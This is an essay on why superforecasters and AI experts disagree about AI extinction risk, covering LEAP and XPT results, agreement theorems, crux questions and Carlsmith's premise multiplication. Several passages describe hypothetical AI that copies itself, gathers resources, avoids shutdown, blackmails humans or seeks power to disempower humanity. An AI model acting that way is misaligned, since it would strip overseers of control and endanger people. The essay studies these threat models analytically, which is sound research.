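Superforecasters on the LEAP panel have since changed their minds about AI. In the panel's first wave, in summer 2025, panelists predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Panelists answered again in April and May 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

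| Average expected level by 2040 | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between superforecasters and experts roughly halved, from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. Most participants changed their answers only a little, with 74% staying within one level of their first answer.

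On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. Their median date for AGI, if it arrives this century, is 2047, versus 2050 for experts. They expect AI to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028, while experts expect this by 2030. In the XPT, superforecasters gave the later date for advanced AI, although that tournament used a different definition and a different group of experts.

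This convergence has limited bearing on extinction, because the Richter scale measures how important AI will be, not whether its effects will be good or bad. A superforecaster could raise their rating of AI from the level of credit cards to that of electricity without becoming more worried. When asked about AI's effect on the United States over 20 years, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected it to be positive.

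AI progress has already reached or nearly reached some of LEAP's forecasts. In spring 2026, experts and superforecasters thought that by the end of the year the best AI would complete software tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the research organisation METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

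Progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) asked experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of them in 25 years. In August and September 2025, the median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026.

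The proof gives no reason to believe superforecasters over experts or the reverse, because both groups, and the public, had given similar answers. But individual experts differed. A quarter of them had given at least a 50% chance of such a proof by 2030, and another quarter had given 10% or less. The proof is evidence for the first quarter over the second, by a ratio of at least 5 to 1.

Even that comparison needs care, because people read the question differently. Some gave low answers for 2027 and 2030 because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, so a proof from November 2026 could not win before late 2028. A forecaster who thought the question required the prize itself could have expected a proof this soon and still given a low probability.

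The proof is also relevant to the reasons panelists gave for their forecasts. Many who gave low forecasts doubted that AI of the current kind could produce the new ideas such a problem demands. They now have to explain why the Riemann hypothesis was an exception, or revise their view of what AI can do. But someone can accept that AI can do original mathematics and still think it very unlikely to kill everyone.

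### Questions that resolve in 2030

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. Those forecasts were made about eight years ahead, so researchers will be able to see whether the people who did well over three years also did well over eight. The institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over eight years hold different views about extinction. If accuracy over eight years is as weakly related to those views as accuracy over three, it will be harder to attribute the weak relationship to the short time span of the earlier questions.

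Some of the questions bear more directly on the dispute about AI than benchmark scores do. They cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, and the share of the American economy made up of software and information services. If AI keeps passing tests but these figures barely change, that would support people who think society limits the effects of new technology. Large changes would count against that view, though they would not show that AI was dangerous.

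Another question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. The result could therefore be much stronger evidence against the superforecasters' view of AI progress than against the experts'.

LEAP will have its own test in 2030, when panelists are due to say whether AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert expected 23% of them to choose "rapid". According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it because the question had asked people to predict the panel's opinions. An expert who thought rapid progress likely could have given a low number if she expected her colleagues to disagree.

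## Why did months of argument change so few minds?

The questions that resolve in 2030 are still years away, and we may learn little from them about 2100, but forecasters can debate the risks now. The XPT's organisers hoped that people who disagreed about extinction would disagree less once they had to explain their reasoning to each other, so they built months of debate into the tournament and paid for good arguments.

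### Four stages and a prize for persuasion

Karger described the design to Rodriguez and Harris. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The expert teams combined all the fields, so an AI researcher might work with specialists in nuclear weapons or disease. In the third stage, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts worked together. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and the organisers asked for their reasons at every stage. Karger estimated that they wrote more than five million words.

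The organisers asked applicants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks, and offered between $2,000 and $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy. Some of the money was for persuasion, with cash prizes for participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their teammates. The Forecasting Research Institute also tested bonuses for people who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

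These prizes gave people a reason to argue well but less reason to listen. A superforecaster who won over three experts might earn a bonus, while the experts would earn nothing for changing their minds. The experts could hope for a better accuracy score on a question about 2024 if the new view was right, but not on a question about 2100. Teammates may also have voted for arguments they already liked, especially in the second stage, when nobody from the other side was on the team.

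### How far the estimates moved

Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament. The clearest movement was on extinction from AI by 2100.

| Extinction from AI by 2100 | First private forecast | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts' median | 6% | 3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
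| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 7.9 |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians halved in percentage points and shrank by about a third as a ratio. It narrowed only because the experts' median fell. The superforecasters' median also fell, which took it further from the experts' original view. If it had stayed at 0.5%, the experts' final median would have been six times as high.

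Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he wouldn't put much weight even on this. The change is statistically significant (p below 0.05) if the forecasts are treated as independent, but teammates had been reading each other's arguments for months, so the roughly 30 AI experts may amount to far fewer than 30 independent observations. The experts may also have been reacting to the news, because AI safety was getting more attention at the time. If the first median includes people who later dropped out, and those people were more worried than the ones who stayed, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

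The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published two reviews of the tournament report in 2024. In a later comment under an announcement by the Forecasting Research Institute, it said the journal version had not taken up several of the reviewers' major suggestions, including a request for more statistical inference. The Unjournal had used an AI model to compare the versions and acknowledged that the model might be wrong. More statistical inference would help, since an analysis that treated each team as one observation, for example, could show whether the experts' forecasts moved more than chance would explain.

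### Why ideal reasoners would have agreed

A theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 implies that it would be very strange for ideal reasoners to still disagree after months of argument, though such disagreement is unsurprising in politics.

Aumann considered two people with a common prior, meaning they assign the same probabilities to everything before either receives private information. Each then learns something different and updates on it perfectly. Aumann proved that if their new estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, they must be equal. Estimates are common knowledge if both people know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

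To see how this can happen, take two engineers, Anna and Ben, who both start with a 10% credence that a dam will fail this century, or odds of 1 to 9. Anna reads a survey of the rock and finds a result that is four times as likely if the dam will fail as if it won't. Her odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. Ben reads inspection records that halve his odds to 1 to 18, or 5%. They then tell each other their estimates. Ben knows that Anna started at 10%, so he can work out that her evidence multiplied her odds by four, and Anna can work out that Ben's halved his. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, given whether the dam fails, both engineers now calculate the odds as

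$$\frac{1}{9}\times 4\times\frac{1}{2}=\frac{2}{9}$$

or about 18%. They agree without showing each other a single document.

Two such people may still disagree after exchanging estimates once. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved that they will agree after a finite number of rounds if they keep announcing their revised estimates, as long as each could have learned only finitely many things. The XPT's participants had several rounds and could exchange reasons as well as numbers.

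They did not, however, meet Aumann's conditions. The common prior is probably the most important one to fail. Suppose Ben had started at 0.1% instead of 10%. After sharing all their evidence, Anna would still be at 18%, but Ben would be at 0.2%. Shared evidence that multiplies the odds by $L$ does so for both of them, so it cancels out of the ratio between their odds:

$$\frac{o_{\text{Anna}}\times L}{o_{\text{Ben}}\times L}=\frac{o_{\text{Anna}}}{o_{\text{Ben}}}$$

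Anna's odds would be 111 times Ben's before either had seen any evidence, and still 111 times Ben's once they had shared all of it. Both of the XPT's medians fell, as they would if two groups with different priors had seen the same reassuring evidence. The match is loose, because the AI experts' odds halved while the superforecasters' fell by only a quarter.

A prior also includes views about how to read evidence. When a company delays a new AI model after it fails a safety test, one person may take the delay as evidence that precautions work, while another takes the failure as evidence that the models are getting harder to control. The participants' priors probably differed, especially if Karger is right that they disagreed about how fragile the world is.

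The participants' estimates were not common knowledge either. Karger and colleagues found that those most concerned about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts. This is the easiest condition to fix, since organisers can show everyone the numbers, and teams could see each other's forecasts in the tournament's last stage.

Perfect updating is the least realistic condition, and each person must also trust that the others meet it. Karger recalled arguments in which an expert based a forecast on Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster objected that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Among Aumann's ideal reasoners, Ord's number would be excellent evidence because it would sum up everything he knew. The superforecaster had a point about real estimates, particularly if several experts had taken theirs from the same book. These exchanges made no progress. Karger saw more movement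 when someone pointed to a particular fact that another person had overlooked.

Even a forecaster who updates perfectly may have good reason to move only slightly. To go from 0.5% to 6%, a superforecaster would need evidence about 13 times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. A well-written argument is rarely that strong, because a clever advocate can usually write one for either side. The XPT also paid people for being persuasive, which gave listeners another reason to discount how convincing an argument sounded.

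### Less fear of being proved wrong

Two perfect reasoners with different priors could therefore have argued for four months and still disagreed about as much as they did at the start. In their 2025 article, Karger and colleagues suggest that the participants did not reason perfectly. They propose that people search more freely for evidence that confirms their views when they face less risk of embarrassing feedback.

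Someone who predicts that AI will fail a certain test in 2024 knows that everyone can soon check, so she has a reason to look for facts against her view before she commits to it. That reason largely disappears for a forecast about 2100, because she will probably die before anyone can check it. She can collect the arguments she likes and look for flaws in the others.

Karger and colleagues cite two findings in support. Participants who were strongly concerned about AI made particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. That could happen if they had mostly looked for arguments on their own side and assumed everyone else found those arguments equally convincing.

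The difference between long-range and short-range forecasts is equally consistent with sincere disagreement. Someone who thinks that current AI is fairly harmless but that the AI of 2060 could be lethal should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100, even if she has weighed the evidence fairly. Small disagreements about rates of change have a similar effect. If one forecaster expects some measure of AI's power to grow by 10% a year and another expects 20%, their predictions differ by a factor of only 1.19 after two years, but nearly 900 after 78.

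Karger made much the same point to Rodriguez and Harris. An exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line at first, which may be why the most and least worried participants gave such similar short-term forecasts.

The worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts, and a sincere view about AI can't explain a mistake about their colleagues. But they could have made this mistake without searching for evidence selectively. People who work with others who worry about AI may have an unrepresentative picture of opinion. Anyone who is more worried than most and guesses other people's views partly from her own will also guess too high. A sceptic who does the same will guess too low, but the error may look small in percentage points. If the true median is 3%, a sceptic who guesses 0% is wrong by three points, while a worried participant who guesses 20% is wrong by 17.

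If fear of feedback keeps people honest with themselves, a lack of that fear should affect sceptics too. They have even less to fear, because anyone who gave extinction one chance in a billion will look right if humanity survives. Both findings concern only the worried side, so they don't show whether the sceptics were searching just as selectively.

A better test would compare how far people moved on near and distant questions. If Karger and colleagues are right, participants should have been more willing to change their minds about 2024 than about 2100. The tournament produced too little data to check this, which Karger called a flaw. It had 45 short-run questions spread over many subjects, and the organisers struggled to get people to answer the same ones early and late. The convergence Karger did report was on extinction by 2050 and 2100, the questions with the longest wait for feedback.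 That counts slightly against the explanation, but there are no short-run figures to compare it with.

The size of the disagreement at different dates doesn't settle the question either. The gap between superforecasters' and AI experts' probabilities of extinction from AI is larger for 2100 than for 2030 in percentage points, as one would expect if people were less careful when feedback was further away, but it is smaller as a ratio.

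Researchers could get clearer evidence by asking all participants the same question but telling a random half that a panel would later question them in public about their reasoning about 2100. If that half became more willing to revise their estimates, fear of embarrassment would matter even on questions that nobody can score. Otherwise, different priors would look like the better explanation.

### Dropout, slow replies and team loyalty

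Some participants blame the tournament itself. According to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, about 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, compared with 51% of the experts. At those rates, a team meant to have ten of each would have had about eight superforecasters and five experts. Only seven biorisk experts gave final answers on their own subject, so a superforecaster with doubts about engineered viruses might have had no teammate who worked on them.

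Participants who stayed were often tired. One noted that superforecasters and experts began talking to each other only after months of work, when the organisers no longer required forum posts as they had during the first team stage. This participant later added that other causes mattered more, including experts' bias towards overrating the risks and superforecasters' bias towards underrating them.

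Another participant said the effort wore down his motivation. A single initial forecast about pandemics took him around 90 minutes. Replies to his notes often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten most of his reasoning. Other people's notes seemed hastily written, and most of his dozen or so teammates used anonymous usernames. He thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging, and he liked the idea of experts answering only the questions they knew something about.

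A third participant said he had often changed his mind in conversation but wasn't sure he had ever done so in a comment thread, and had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. Elsewhere online, one participant complained that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, though another replied that the best discussions came in the later stages. Karger accepts part of this criticism. He told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers had not required anyone to join video calls, and that nobody had stepped in to help when two people were stuck.

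The order of the stages may have made persuasion harder. Participants first worked only within their own group, so by the time they met the other side they may have had a team position to defend. One participant wondered whether strong team identities had made both groups stubborn. The medians only partly fit this idea. Both groups' estimates fell, but if discussion among like-minded people had pushed each group towards its own extreme, the experts' estimates should have risen. They could, however, have risen in the second stage and fallen back by the end.

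These complaints are believable, but they can't explain everything. The Forecasting Research Institute found that few minds changed even among the most active participants. If fatigue and silence had been the main obstacles, the people who kept writing should have moved noticeably more than the rest. But the most active participants may also have had the strongest opinions, which would hide some of the effect of taking part.

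Slow comment threads can't be the whole explanation either. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people to debate AI risk alone. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on it and, in Karger's view, largely came to understand each other's arguments, but their estimates barely converged. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have been enough.

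## What do the two sides disagree about?

The XPT covered so many dangers that its organisers learned little about why people disagreed over any one of them. In April and May 2023 some of them studied disagreement about AI alone, using adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT, and 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well.

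The project lasted eight weeks. The sceptics read essays on the case for AI risk and questioned outside experts. Both groups argued on a forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator.

| Probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
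| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six attributed this to how governments and the public had reacted to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had told them.

The definition of existential catastrophe explains only part of the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics thought this much more likely than an existential catastrophe, but their median was still only 1%, compared with 32% for the concerned group.

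Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations: that the groups had not engaged properly with each other's arguments, that they expected different things by 2030, that they expected different things in the longer run, and that they disagreed about matters much broader than AI.

### Did the two sides misunderstand each other?

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. In a survey at the end, everyone listed the three best arguments on each side. For the sceptical side, the concerned participants wrote that extinction would require many unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics had given much the same reasons. For the concerned side, the sceptics wrote that nobody knows how to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals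 their makers intend, and that competition makes companies careless.

Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that the groups had not simply misunderstood each other. But a person can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants still thought the other side had misunderstood them.

Misunderstanding may matter more among AI specialists in general. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, about a tenth of those invited. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term. It means that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as resources and protection from being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. The least concerned respondents knew the least about such concepts, and Field recommends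 explaining them better. But people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their worry may have led to their knowledge. The sceptics of 2023 also hardly changed their forecasts after learning the concepts thoroughly.

Scholars who have tried adversarial collaboration on other subjects rarely abandon their theories either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as "complicated".

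### How to measure a crux

If the groups understood each other, they may have disagreed because they expected different things from the next few years. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the risk. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and turned the most promising into questions, nearly all of which will have answers by 2030.

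For each question, a forecaster gave the probability that the event $C$ would happen, and her probability of the catastrophe $U$ if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues could then work out her probability if $C$ did not happen, because her present estimate has to be the average of the two:

$$P(U) = P(C)\,P(U\mid C) + P(\neg C)\,P(U\mid \neg C)$$

A concerned forecaster who puts the risk at 25% might have as her crux some event, such as a breakthrough in alignment, that she gives a 20% chance. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will rise to 29.7%. The weighted average is $0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1% might also have a crux with a 20% chance, but his estimate would rise to 3.37% if it happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't.

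The value of information combines the size of these changes with their probability. It is the amount by which a forecaster expects her logarithmic penalty to fall once she knows the answer:

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\bigl(P(U\mid C),\,P(U)\bigr) + P(\neg C)\,D\bigl(P(U\mid \neg C),\,P(U)\bigr)$$

$$D(p,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

Here $D(p,q)$ is the extra penalty she would expect if the right probability were $p$ and she kept saying $q$. Rosenberg and colleagues then divide the result by the value of asking an oracle whether the catastrophe will happen. The concerned forecaster's crux is worth about 5% of the oracle's answer, and the sceptic's is worth between 9% and 10%. These examples match the strength of the best question Rosenberg and colleagues found for each group's median member.

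The averaging rule also limits how far a sceptic can expect her estimate to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.12% can give at most a 0.6% chance to it ever reaching 20%, since $0.6\% \times 20\%$ is already 0.12%. By contrast, a concerned forecaster at 20% could consistently give an 80% chance to ending up at 0.12%, if she expected the evidence to be reassuring and would be nearly certain of disaster otherwise. Sceptics who say that hardly any event by 2030 is likely to change their minds much may be stubborn, but a coherent person with their estimate would have to say the same.

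### The best shared crux

Learning the answer to a crux can change two people's forecasts without bringing them closer together. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore also calculated how far apart a sceptic and a concerned participant should expect to be after learning the answer, for each of the 121 possible pairs.

The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%.

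Rosenberg and colleagues call one fairly typical pair Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so the gap would widen to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Blake gave METR a 15% chance of finding the abilities and Yael gave it 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combined into 22%. They therefore expected a gap of about 21.5 points, roughly 5% smaller than before.

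Even this 5% depends on giving weight to Blake's forecast of what METR will find. Using Yael's forecast of 31.5% alone, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points, because her current estimate already averages over both possible answers. The question would narrow the gap mainly by making Yael less worried if METR finds no dangerous abilities.

Faster American economic growth, a law requiring tests of AI systems, and review articles and hit apps written by AI would not change the median participant's estimate in either group. Learning whether AI had solved new mathematical problems would change the median estimates only slightly.

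Several cruxes together might close more of the gap, but Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask about combinations. People also may not be able to predict their own reactions. The concerned group was asked what their estimate would be if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. Their median answer was 37% after ten minutes' thought, but 17% after about an hour, which was below their usual figure. They also expected new policies to have little effect on their estimates, yet several lowered their estimates during the project because policymakers had begun to take AI seriously.

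### What each side wants to know

Apart from the METR question, the two groups were mostly interested in different questions. The concerned group cared most about alignment. Their median estimate would fall from 25% to 2% if there were a theoretical solution that most people who had studied it carefully thought should work, while the sceptics' median would not change. The sceptics were more interested in new lethal technologies and in AI systems that visibly sought power. Many of them doubted that anything could kill everyone, so evidence of such a technology would address their main objection.

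For each group, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether, in 2030, the median XPT superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say that their estimates of the probability of catastrophe had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's own estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same.

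This made the researchers' opinions the strongest source of further disagreement. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30% and would lower that to 15% if the researchers became less worried, or raise it to 33.8% if they did not. Riley was paired with a sceptic whose estimate was close to zero and would not change either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, so the expected gap between their estimates grew by about 10%. One of the five researchers is Paul Christiano. His warning of a high risk of AI takeover in November 2026 does not suggest that his estimate has halved.

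Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants were more likely to treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that important evidence had appeared than to simply copy their peers. But this means each group discounts evidence that reaches it through the other group's experts, which makes it harder for any report or survey to persuade both.

In a related project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by individually interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked which events would change each person's estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 questions, arranged in trees so that later events depended on earlier ones. Eight superforecasters then gave the forecasts needed to calculate how informative each question was.

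McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones, and those resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative. One of the best asked whether AI systems would take away basic freedoms on a large scale by 2030, for instance by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting. Its answer was 3.55% as informative as an oracle's, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

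Most publicly discussed questions, then, may be poor tests of the dispute, and better ones are possible. But there were only eight raters, so one person's answers could shift the averages considerably. Nobody has yet found a near-term question that comes close to settling the dispute. McCaslin and colleagues also saw weak signs of the division found in 2023. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harms, while experts also valued questions about alignment. Since all the experts were worried and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, the study can't separate the effects of expertise from those of worry.

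### The next thousand years

The groups disagreed less about whether AI would become powerful than about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045. The sceptics didn't expect this until 2450, and three of the 11 answered "never".

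The sceptics gave several reasons for this delay. The last few per cent of tasks might be the hardest, as the makers of self-driving cars discovered. They also argued that an AI would need good robots to gain power over the physical world, and that those might take much longer to build. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, because of cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant. Concerned participants replied that an AI could pay, persuade or blackmail humans to do physical work, and that AI able to do research would speed up the remaining development.

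At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included human extinction through AI, a loss of half the population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

| Median probability of any of these outcomes | Before 2100 | 2100 to 2200 | 2200 to 3023 | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 7.6% | 12% | 20% | 30% |
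| Concerned | 35% | 3% | 1% | 40% |

The two groups almost agree on the probability of the wider set of outcomes over a thousand years. Widening the set of outcomes reduces the disagreement more than lengthening the period does. The concerned group's median probability for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set by 2100 the ratio is 4.6, and over a thousand years it is 1.3.

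Two groups can give similar total probabilities while fearing different outcomes. The concerned group's median probability that an AI would deliberately cause human extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with 0.02% for the sceptics. For a large drop in well-being caused by people misusing AI, the medians were 2% for the concerned group and 4% for the sceptics. Much of the sceptics' 7.6% may therefore refer to outcomes in which billions of people are alive but miserable.

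Some readers found the emphasis on extinction misleading for a different reason. One commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement largely shared the concerned group's estimates for extremely bad outcomes, but thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely. The commenter also asked whether AI would count as having "displaced" humans if people freely followed the advice of AI systems that served their interests. Participants who answered that question differently could give dates centuries apart even if they expected the same future.

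Part of the long-run dispute is about economic growth. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance of "transformative" growth, meaning a year before 2070 in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Even the lowest estimate from a concerned participant was above the highest from a sceptic. Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Growth that fast might mean that people had learned to control powerful AI, or that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

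In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a technology podcast into statements of fact, forecasts, definitions, claims about causes, and values. Across more than 9,000 pairings of an optimistic and a pessimistic conclusion about existential risk, the speakers disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, and seldom about current facts. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but LeCun expects defences to keep pace with dangerous AI, while Yampolskiy thinks permanent control is impossible. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of opinion, and the models had to infer many unstated premises, especially values. But the result agrees with the 2023 project, in which many sceptics thought their own low estimates were still worryingly high, and one argued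 that policy should be the same for a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as for a 25% chance.

### Slow change or a more intelligent species

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. They differed over which claim was extraordinary.

The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. Old technologies linger, companies take years to adopt new ones, and people respond to dangers once they see them. Humanity has also survived for hundreds of thousands of years and lives almost everywhere, including places that are very hard to reach. The sceptics therefore thought that the claim that AI will kill nearly everyone within a lifetime needs far better support than a chain of plausible reasoning. Blake suspected that worried people had spent too long developing frightening theories among themselves, and cited the Y2K computer scare as a precedent.

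The concerned group reasoned from what happened to animals that met a more intelligent species. When humans spread across the world, large mammals died out on most continents. Humans did not have to hate these animals to destroy them, and an AI far more capable than humans might likewise take the land, energy and materials people depend on while pursuing some other goal. The group therefore saw the claim that humans would survive alongside such an AI as the extraordinary one.

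Blake offered his own animal comparison. People kill the cockroaches in their kitchens, but nobody tries to kill every cockroach on Earth. Both comparisons are between humans and less intelligent animals, yet they lead to opposite conclusions because cockroaches can live on what people leave behind, while many large mammals could not survive human hunting and settlement. Counting the species in each class doesn't show which class humanity resembles more. Philosophers would recognise this as the reference class problem, which Hájek illustrates with his own life expectancy.

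Field found a similar division in the 2025 survey. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, while others saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control. Those who thought AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that people could always switch it off. Academics gave the claim that people could always switch AI off an average rating of 2.9, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers gave it an average of 1.3, though only about ten of them took part.

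Rosenberg and colleagues could not explain why people start with such different views, though training, knowledge of AI, personality and social incentives may contribute. Their evidence for deep differences in outlook is less direct than their evidence on cruxes, because it comes mostly from reading what participants wrote. Still, such differences would explain why the two groups responded so differently to the same facts.

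### Multiplying the steps

The starting points also affect the arithmetic. A concerned participant called Teshi noticed that sceptics tend to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while Teshi and others list the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With four independent steps and a 50% chance for each, the sceptics' method gives a 6% chance of extinction, and Teshi's gives 94%.

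The best-known calculation of this kind is in the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the path to disaster by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. The table compares his estimates with those of an imaginary, more sceptical reader.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
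| People can affordably build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 50% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 60% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 25% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful ways that nobody intended | 65% | 40% |
| They end up permanently disempowering humanity | 40% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% |
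| All six | 5.1% | 0.48% |

The reader never differs from Carlsmith by more than a factor of two, and on most premises they could have a friendly conversation about whose number was better. But Carlsmith's total is nearly 11 times as high. (He later raised his own estimate to more than 10%.)

Smaller differences over individual steps can compound into a gap as large as the one in 2023. If a catastrophe required six steps, someone who gave each a 33% chance would estimate the overall risk at about 0.12%, the sceptics' final median, while someone who gave each a 76% chance would estimate it at about 20%, the concerned group's median. This is only an illustration, because participants did not all reason in six steps.

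Mistakes build up in a similar way. titotal points out that multiplying many uncertain numbers tends to produce a lognormal distribution, in which results vary over orders of magnitude. Suppose a forecaster is typically off by a factor of 1.6 on each of six steps. If her errors are independent, some cancel out, and her final estimate is typically off by a factor of $1.6^{\sqrt{6}}$, or about 3. If a gloomy or cheerful outlook pushes all six errors in the same direction, the factor is $1.6^6$, or about 17. Two forecasters with opposite outlooks can therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of nearly 300.

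Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of each stage makes disasters look less likely than they are. Nate Silver's 2% estimate for Trump's nomination went wrong partly because he treated connected stages as independent. The same could happen with AI. For example, say alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of four steps to disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those chances gives a 6% risk. The true figure is 33%, because if the first step happens, alignment is probably hard, which makes the later steps more likely too.

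Carlsmith's method avoids this in principle, since each of his probabilities assumes the earlier premises, but it is difficult to do well. By the fifth premise, a forecaster has to imagine a world where several things she thought doubtful have happened, and estimate what else would be true there. People may also hesitate to call any step nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90% will give a sequence of 20 practically certain steps at most a 12% chance. A list of steps also describes only one route to disaster, so the final probability leaves out every route that skips a step.

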